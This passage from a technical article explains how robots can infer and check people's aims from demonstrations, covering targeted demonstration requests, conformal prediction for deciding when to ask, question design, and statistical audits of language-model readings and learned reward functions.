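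1. A language model removes features that a typical person would not care about in this task.
2. The program compares each remaining feature's variance with simulated behaviour that either controls the feature or ignores it. It then picks the set of neglected features that best explains the variances.
3. The robot states what it is unsure of, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations that take this into account.
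4. IRL learns from both sets of demonstrations, relying for each feature mainly on the set in which the person attended to it.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup, and four features mattered: the cup's distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and its tilt. Each simulated demonstrator neglected one or two of these features in ten initial demonstrations, then provided up to five targeted ones. The method recovered the reward better than asking about randomly chosen features did, and nearly as well as a version that was given the neglected features. Its advantage remained when the researchers added four irrelevant objects and used GPT-5.2 to filter them out, though when demonstrators neglected two features, the size of the advantage depended on which two.

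The researchers then had 12 people guide a real arm by hand under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was unsure of. They measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards:

| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward |
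|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The difference was statistically significant but small, and came largely from the weighting in step 4. Without that weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming a feature may therefore help mainly by identifying what the person was attending to.

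Naming one feature also led people to control the other features less carefully. A builder who pools the new demonstrations with the old ones, without weighting them, could teach the robot that those other features don't matter. Participants did not find the explanations less work. Five preferred explanations, five preferred to see the robot's behaviour and two preferred no guidance.

The study did not test whether the method can distinguish neglect from indifference. The researchers told participants in advance that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. In a home, someone who doesn't care about the laptop might start avoiding it just because the robot mentioned it. The paper suggests that the robot first ask whether the feature matters, and request a demonstration only if it does.

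### A guarantee from conformal prediction

A builder who wants to promise that a robot will succeed in, say, 85% of cases can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers instead of a single one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) uses it in a system called KnowNo to choose a robot's next step from an ambiguous instruction. The same method could choose between interpretations of a demonstration.

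KnowNo's language model writes four options, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model assigns each option a confidence. Before deployment, the builder collects cases with known right answers and gives each one a score:

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the right option

Suppose there are 19 such cases. For 85% coverage, the builder sorts their scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.85 = 17. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. It acts if only one option remains and asks the person to choose if there are several.

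| Reading | Confidence in a clear case | Confidence in an ambiguous case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep liquids away from electronics | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Avoid this laptop | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Take curved paths | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Robot's choice | Act | Ask about the first two |

The method works because a new case that resembles the calibration cases is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. Its score is therefore among the lowest 17 with a probability of 17/20, or 85%, and in that event the right option is in the set. In general,

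P(right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate the builder accepts. This holds even if the model's stated confidence is badly calibrated, because the known cases determine the threshold. A poor model just leaves more options in the set and asks more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, plans were right 87% of the time with either of two language models. With PaLM 2 the robot asked in 67% of cases, and with GPT-3.5 in 86%.

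In another test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. It chose the right plan in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%, compared with 41% when it never asked questions. However, it asked at least once in 92% of trials, which few households would tolerate for a task like clearing a table.

The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly and the new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so a robot calibrated in offices has no guarantee in a kitchen. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so 85% coverage could mean that the right reading is always in the set for 85% of families and never for the other 15%. A builder who expects minority preferences should check coverage separately for unusual cases.

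Calibration also needs cases with known right answers. For single-step tasks, Ren and colleagues labelled 400 cases in about an hour and a half. For interpretations of what a demonstrator meant, the labels would have to come from the demonstrators, who may approve a pleasant account of what they did even if it is wrong.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *LBAP* (2024) combines the model's confidence with a check on whether the robot can carry out each action. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller sets, which reduced requests for help in its experiments. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) warns that changing a model's settings after calibration can shift its scores and break the guarantee, even when the tasks stay the same. A builder should recalibrate after changing the settings, the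 prompt or the model.

KnowNo asks whenever more than one option remains, however little the choice matters. A builder can avoid many of these questions by using conformal prediction to choose which readings to keep, then comparing the actions they lead to. If one action suits every remaining reading, the robot can take it without asking and without weakening the guarantee that conformal prediction provides.

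### What a question can miss

The wording of a question can lead people to agree with it. If asked "Did you want to keep liquids away from electronics?", many people would say yes because it sounds reasonable, even if they had only wanted a smoother path. Suppose people say yes 95% of the time when the reading is right and 70% when it is wrong. If the reading has a 0.8 probability of being right before the question and there is one alternative, asking lowers the chance of error only from 20% to 18%. With a penalty of 10 for an error, the question is worth 0.2, a fifth of the penalty for asking in the earlier example.

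It usually helps to ask about a case where the readings disagree, such as "Where should I carry the mug if there is a phone on the table?" This question doesn't present one reading as the expected answer. If people answer it correctly 95% of the time under either reading, the chance of error falls to 5% and the question is worth 1.5.

Asking about cases also helps when people don't know their own reasons. Someone who has always carried cups around one corner of the table may not be able to say why, and may make up a reason if pressed. They can still say where they want a particular cup to go. The robot then learns about that case but not necessarily about others, so the builder should choose cases that are likely to come up.

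The interpreter's confident mistakes are the hardest to catch. If it gives a reading a probability of 0.95 but such readings are right only 60% of the time, the rule gives an expected loss of 0.5 and the robot acts, although the real expected loss is 4. The same happens if the true aim is missing from the interpreter's list, as in the wet varnish example. Similarly, in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a feature that the language model removes in step 1 can never prompt a question, however much it varies.

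A builder can partly guard against this by having the robot ask an open question in a small random share of the cases where the rule would have it act. A question such as "Is there anything here I should be careful about?" gives the person a chance to mention the varnish. On most days these questions cause more trouble than they prevent, but without them the robot can only learn of an aim that the interpreter missed by making a mistake that somebody notices.

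## How to audit the reading and the reward built on it

A language model's confident misreadings never trigger a clarifying question, so a builder has to look for them deliberately. An audit should test the readings separately from their effect on the reward, because even a correct reading may not improve the reward. It should test the readings first, because that mostly requires calls to a language model, while testing their effect requires training reward functions and robots.

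The auditor needs a set of demonstrations whose demonstrators stated their aims before they saw any reading. For each demonstration, the auditor lists several possible aims, including the interpreter's suggestion and "something else", and has the interpreter give each a probability. Probabilities are easier to compare than sentences, since "keep drinks off the laptop" and "protect the computer from spills" describe the same aim in different words. The auditor should write down what will count as failure before running anything.

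| Test of the reading | What changes | What to measure | What counts as failure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reword | Nothing at first, then the prompt's wording and the order of the aims | How often two runs name the same aim | Under 90% agreement on clear demonstrations | Repeats from Amin and colleagues; rewording proposed here |
| Delete or reverse evidence | The part of the recording that decides between aims | Change in each aim's probability | The same aim leads after a reversal that should overturn it | Deletion adapted from Gusmão and colleagues; reversal proposed here |
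| Swap identity | The demonstrator's stated culture or expertise | Change in the reading and in the robot's action | A change that known base rates do not justify | Proposed here |
| Insert an opinion | One sentence with the operator's guess | Share of readings that switch to the guess | Any switch to an aim the recording contradicts | Proposed here |
| Blind choice | Nothing | Which reading people pick after seeing only the recording | High confidence where most people cannot tell | Proposed here |
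| Score confidence | Nothing | Brier score against the demonstrators' own accounts | A score no better than one constant confidence would earn | Published measure |

The thresholds are starting points, and a builder should tighten them where mistakes are dangerous. Other researchers may well have already used tests like the ones marked as proposed.

### Repeating and rewording the prompt

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor runs every prompt about ten times. If eight runs produce one aim and two produce another, 29 of the 45 possible pairs of runs agree, or 64%. The auditor needs this baseline for the later tests. If adding an identity label changes the reading in 10% of cases, that is little evidence that the label matters when repeating the same prompt changes the reading just as often.

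A reading that barely changes when the task description is reworded can still be wrong. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score camera images of a robot against a written description of the task, then measured how often it picked the better of two images. Rewording the description lowered this accuracy by only 0.002. But when the model had trained only on opening a drawer and was tested on closing it, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about chance. The paraphrase test did not reveal this problem. The researchers attribute much of the drop to the benchmark, whose reward for closing the drawer is mostly all or nothing, and the model was much better at ranking moments within expert attempts.

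### Deleting or reversing the decisive evidence

In the mug and laptop example, the decisive evidence is that the person carries a book straight over the laptop. That raises the probability of "keep liquids away from electronics" from 0.70 to 0.97. If the person instead carries the book around the laptop, the likelihoods become 0.2 for that aim and 0.95 for the other two, and its probability falls to 0.33. The table sets these values beside two imaginary interpreters:

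| Evidence in the prompt | Bayes' rule | Interpreter that uses the recording | Interpreter that guesses from object names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug goes around, book goes over | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mug goes around | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mug goes around, book goes around | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Both interpreters look equally good when given the full recording. As a control for deleting the part that shows the aim, the auditor also deletes an equally long stretch that has no bearing on it, which should change nothing. Another useful test is to delete the whole recording and leave only the names of the objects. If the interpreter still gives the same reading with the same confidence, the demonstration contributed nothing, even if the reading is right.

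In the closest published test, by Gusmão and colleagues, GPT-4o was no more accurate when given a whole plan than when given a tenth of it. They removed actions at random, so a missing action may not have mattered, but an auditor can choose to remove the one that matters. They also suggest replacing the names of objects with meaningless ones, because language models plan much worse without familiar names. That test suits puzzles better than household tasks, because nobody could infer a worry about spills if the objects had names like "object 7".

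### Swapping identities and inserting opinions

The identity test uses the same recording in each run but changes a label in the prompt, such as calling the demonstrator a beginner or an expert, or naming Mexico or Japan. Some change in the reading may be right, because a beginner is more likely to slip, and in the knocked-cup example that one word properly reversed the robot's behaviour. The auditor should therefore use two sets of cases. In the first, the recording makes the aim clear, for instance because the person stops and picks up the cup, and the label should make almost no difference. In the second, the recording leaves the aim unclear, and the label may change the odds as far as known base rates support. For the family with the holy book, that meant moving from 20 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, and no further. Adding an irrelevant label, such as the demonstrator's shoe size, shows how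 much any extra sentence changes the reading.

Each recording is compared with itself, so only the readings that change are informative. Suppose a label turns 10 right readings wrong and 2 wrong readings right. If the label made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

For the opinion test, the auditor adds an opinion from the operator that the recording contradicts, such as "I think she is tidying the desk". In a second version, the auditor instead adds a relevant fact, such as "the mug was empty". A good interpreter gives little weight to the operator's opinion and a lot to the fact. Running only the first version would reward a model for ignoring whatever the operator says, and Ma and colleagues found that training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence. The auditor should treat the demonstrator's own opinion separately, because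 it is evidence about the demonstrator's aim.

### Asking people who saw only the demonstration

The auditor shows people the recording without the task description, the interpreter's explanation or the demonstrator's account. They choose from a randomly ordered list of the interpreter's reading, two near misses, a reading from an unrelated demonstration and "can't tell". Most of the test's difficulty comes from the near misses. "Pack painting supplies" is a plausible alternative to "pack art supplies", whereas the generic sentence in GIFT's own check was easy to rule out.

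If the interpreter is 95% confident but 12 of 20 people choose "can't tell", its confidence came from something other than the recording, probably the operator's prompt or the model's generalization prior. If people agree with the interpreter, that is weaker evidence that the recording supports the reading, because people, like language models, tend to assume that the demonstrator chose well. This test shows only whether the recording supports the reading, so the demonstrator's own account is needed to check whether the reading is right.

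### Scoring stated confidence

The Brier score averages the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. Suppose demonstrators' accounts settle whether 100 readings are right:

| Stated confidence | Readings | Right | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 15.0 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 18 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 10.8 |

The score is 25.8/100, or 0.258. Since 60 of the 100 readings were right, stating 0.6 every time would have scored 0.24, which is better, so this interpreter fails.

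The stated confidence still carries some useful information. Readings with a stated confidence of 0.9 were right 70% of the time, and those with 0.6 were right 45% of the time. If the builder treats 0.9 as 0.7 and 0.6 as 0.45, the score on the same cases falls to 0.225, which beats the constant. The builder should test this correction on fresh cases before using it, because any correction looks good on the cases that produced it.

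### Replacing the reading

The second half of the audit tests what the reading does to the reward:

| Test of the effect | What changes | What to measure | What counts as failure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reading | The reading alone, with the same demonstrations | Regret, and behaviour in new scenes | The real reading does no better than none or a shuffled one | Removal published; shuffled and wrong readings proposed here |
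| Compare rewards | The reading behind each reward | EPIC or STARC distance | The reward is no closer to the one from the demonstrator's own statement than a shuffled reading's is | Published measures; this use proposed here |
| Optimise hard | How thoroughly the robot searches for high scores | What the robot does | The score rises while the person likes the result less | Published |
| Find disagreements | The scene | Which path the person chooses | The person prefers the path from a rival reading | Proposed here |

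For the first test, the auditor trains the reward five times on the same demonstrations: with the interpreter's reading, with no reading, with a shuffled reading (one written for another demonstration), with a deliberately wrong reading such as "keep liquids close to electronics", and with the demonstrator's own statement. Amin and colleagues tested GIFT without the reading, and Hwang and colleagues compared the language model's masks with perfect masks and with no masks.

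| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No reading does as well as the real one | The demonstrations or the model's common sense were enough |
| A shuffled reading does as well as the real one | Something other than the reading's content helps, such as a longer prompt |
| The wrong reading does no harm | The system ignores the reading, or the demonstrations outweigh it |
| The wrong reading does harm however many demonstrations follow | Nothing in the system can correct a misreading |
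| The demonstrator's statement does much better | The interpreter is the weak point |

The third result has two possible explanations, and the auditor can tell them apart by repeating the test with a single demonstration. If the wrong reading does harm with one demonstration but not with ten, the demonstrations are correcting it. The number needed to correct it is worth recording, because a household would have to give that many demonstrations to overcome a misreading.

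Relevance masks allow a quicker check, which is to add random noise to the numbers that are irrelevant to a preference and measure how much the reward varies. When Hwang and colleagues did this on their real robot, Masked IRL's reward varied less than those of the other methods, so the masks did shape what it learned. The list of irrelevant numbers has to come from the person, because if it comes from the mask and the mask wrongly excludes the laptop, a reward that ignores the laptop will still pass the check.

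### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A robot that behaves well in the test room may have a reward that fails in the next room. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes comparing rewards directly, without training a robot. Subtracting one reward from the other would not work, because doubling a reward or adding the shaping terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes its values without changing the best behaviour.

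Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes such differences first:

1. Convert each reward R to a standard version:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

2. Find the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a sample of moves.
3. Compute distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The robot moves from situation s to s′ by taking action a, and E is the average over randomly drawn situations S and S′ and actions A. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

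Suppose a mug is either near a laptop or far from it, and a move earns 1 if it ends far away. A second reward adds shaping, with γ = 0.9 and Φ equal to 10 for "far" and 0 for "near":

| Move | First reward | Second reward | Standard version of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to near | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Near to far | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Far to near | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Far to far | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second reward, moves from "near" average 5, moves from "far" average −5, and all four moves average 0. For the move from near to far, the formula gives 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. Without the first step, the distance between the two rewards would be 0.38. With it, the distance is 0, which is correct because both rewards lead to the same behaviour.

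Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on how much true reward a robot can lose by optimising the wrong reward:

loss ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is larger when the sample of moves misses what trained robots do. The limit is loose. With K = 1, ‖R‖ = 1, γ = 0.9 and a distance of 0.1, it is 16, but if the reward for each move lies between −1 and 1, no two ways of behaving can differ by more than 20 in total discounted reward.

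Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that EPIC also counts some differences that cannot affect any decision. Suppose a push sends a cup left or right with equal chance. Paying 2 for left and 0 for right is worth the same as paying 1 either way, because the robot cannot choose the outcome, but EPIC can treat the two rewards as different. STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of measures that remove this difference too. One version uses

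c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the total reward that some fixed way of behaving would earn from s, and the average runs over the outcomes S′ that the action can really have. STARC then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between them.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured relative to the difference between the best and worst totals the robot could earn. EPIC has no such guarantee. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with actual regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC distance.

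Using STARC requires knowing, or at least sampling, what actions do in a particular environment, so it suits an audit for one kind of home. EPIC doesn't require this, so it is useful when nobody knows where the robot will work. But as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes, EPIC evaluates learned rewards in situations they weren't trained on, where their values are inaccurate. For example, it might evaluate a randomly drawn move in which the mug jumps across the room.

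Estimates are also noisy when positions vary continuously, as they do for a robot arm. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and an equivalent one as 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite, so they ranked the rewards correctly despite the wrong values. An auditor can include an equivalent copy and a random reward as reference points and see where the other rewards fall between them.

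Both measures work best with a true reward to compare against, which a household cannot supply. The reward trained on the demonstrator's own statement is a reasonable substitute. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar rewards from different methods and trusting the larger groups, because more methods agree on them. That reasoning fails if all the methods use the same interpreter.

### Errors that a win rate misses

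Masked IRL and GIFT reported win rates on sampled pairs of trajectories. Suppose a learned reward is right except on 1% of trajectories, which it scores far too highly. Only about 2% of pairs include one of these, so the win rate is at least 98%. But a robot that generates 100 candidate paths and takes the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of finding a misscored one. Generating 1,000 raises that chance to over 99.99%.

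Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate the problem in a maze. It matches the true reward everywhere except around one spot far from the goal, where it pays more than the goal does. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward on three samples of behaviour, then trained agents on it. "Learned from labels" is an ordinary learned reward, for comparison:

| Reward | Distance on random behaviour | Distance on expert behaviour | Distance on a mixture | True return after training |
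|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 |
| Learned from labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked identical to the true reward on expert behaviour because experts never go near the false goal, so an auditor who tests a reward only on good demonstrations would approve it. Only the mixture of expert and random steps revealed the difference, because the expert steps got the agent around the wall and the random ones took it off the direct route.

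Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a learned reward can lead to bad behaviour at any fixed level of average error on realistic test data, if there is a bad way of behaving that stays in situations the data rarely contain. A low enough error does guarantee good behaviour, and Lukas Fluri gives a formula for the required level in a post about the paper, *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions*. If the rarest situation has a probability of one in a million and the robot may lose at most 10% of the achievable reward, the average error must stay below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range, even in the most favourable case. Fluri stresses that this is a worst-case analysis and that neural networks usually do better.

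In experiments, accuracy on pairs can also poorly predict the results of training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy on examples from the training set predicted which one would train a better language model much more reliably than their accuracy on a standard benchmark did. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), rewards that clearly differed in how well they predicted preferences led to policies that performed about equally well. So a higher win rate may not noticeably improve the robot's behavior.

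The remedy is to optimise each reward as hard as the deployed robot will, preferably harder, and have the person watch the resulting paths in simulation. Paths that look wrong are then added to the test set.

### Finding scenes where rival readings disagree

Two readings that suit the same demonstrations may lead to different behaviour in only a few scenes, and a random sample can miss them. The auditor can have a program vary the objects and their positions and score each scene by how much is at stake:

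stake = [R₁(τ₁) − R₁(τ₂)] + [R₂(τ₂) − R₂(τ₁)]

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards from the two readings, put on a common scale, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the best paths under each. Take "keep liquids away from electronics" and "avoid this laptop", with the earlier weights of −1 per unit of length and −2 per moment near something the reading protects. The straight path is 5 units long and the detour 7:

| Scene | Best path for "liquids" | Best path for "this laptop" | Stake |
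|---|---|---|---|
| Mug passes the laptop for 3 moments | Detour | Detour | 0 |
| Mug passes a phone for 3 moments | Detour | Straight | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Mug passes a row of phones for 10 moments | Detour | Straight | 18 + 2 = 20 |

The person then sees the scene with both paths drawn, in random order and without the readings, and picks one. An automatic search tends to produce strange scenes, so the auditor should discard any that would never occur. The auditor should also include a few randomly chosen scenes, because a search for disagreement between the readings will not reveal an error they share. For example, both readings are wrong in the same way if the demonstrator was avoiding wet varnish.

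### How many cases an audit needs

An audit that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 59 independent cases would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So after 59 cases without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. If one case fails, the auditor needs 93 cases in total to say the same. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 cases with no failures.

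Comparing two groups takes many more. Suppose readings are right 90% of the time for one group of households and 80% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

7.85 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196

cases, or 200 in round numbers. To tell 90% from 85%, each group needs about 680. An audit of 50 cases per group that finds no significant difference therefore says very little about fairness.

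These numbers assume independent cases. Ten runs on one recording are not ten cases, and ten demonstrations from one family are worth less than ten from different families. If n cases come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 200 cases from 20 families and a correlation of 0.3, that is 200/3.7, or about 54.

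### Who should audit

Checking hundreds of readings by hand is slow, so a builder may want a second language model to do it. That works well only if the two models make different mistakes, and recent evidence suggests they often don't.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation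 of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

A panel of model judges has the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. By the formula for grouped cases, the nine are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all fail together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, so using a different model as the judge does not by itself remove the bias.

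Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the interpreter accepts 10% of false claims and the auditing model accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, they would jointly accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, they would jointly accept about 2.5%, so disagreement between them would reveal only about half of the false claims the auditing model accepts.

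Accuracy is a better reason than origin for choosing a second model as the auditor, although the usual advice is to take one from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested that advice on 15 open models, using classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

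They also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The auditor separately asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the person would take this detour with an empty mug" and "the person would not take this detour with an empty mug". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. In their example, 10 of 100 pairs contain a shared error, but only 6 of those show up as contradictions.

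None of these studies tested how language models read demonstrations, but the models share cultural defaults, so there is little reason to expect them to do better there. Language models are still useful for generating paraphrases, near misses and test scenes, and ordinary code can do the counting. People should judge whether a reading is right. Demonstrators know their own aims, strangers can say what the recording supports, and other members of the household can say whether they want the robot to behave that way. The people who wrote the prompts shouldn't choose the cases.

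The builder should also have people review a random sample of cases, because people who review only the cases where two models disagree will miss the errors both models make.

### What to log and when to audit again

Tracing a mistake back to its cause takes a record of every step between the recording and the robot's action. For each reading, the builder should log:

- the exact version and settings of the language model, and the full prompt
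- the recording and the reference trajectory
- every reading the model proposed, with its stated confidence, and the one the system used
- the mask, mapping or code that followed from it, and the learned weights
- what the robot did in new scenes, and what the person said or corrected

These logs describe private homes, so the builder should keep them in the household where possible and set a date for deleting them. The builder can keep a permanent set of test cases from demonstrators who agree to this.

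| What happened | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, settings or prompt | All tests of the reading on the stored cases, then the tests of the effect if any robot action changes |
| New group of users | Blind choice and confidence scores, with at least 59 fresh cases from that group |
| New rooms, objects or tasks | The search for disagreements and the reward comparison |
| New planner or robot | The tests of the effect, because a better planner finds more of the reward's errors |
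| A serious mistake | The logged case, step by step, then whichever test should have caught it |
| An unusual number of corrections | A random sample of recent cases |

The builder can decide in advance how many corrections should trigger an alarm. If people normally correct 4 tasks in 100, 10 or more corrections in the next 100 tasks would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A sudden fall in corrections is also worth investigating, because people may have stopped bothering to make them.

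If a company hosts the interpreter and can update it without notice, the builder should rerun a few stored cases every week. But once the builder has adjusted the prompt until all the stored cases pass, they no longer show how well the interpreter will do on new ones, so the next audit needs fresh demonstrations.
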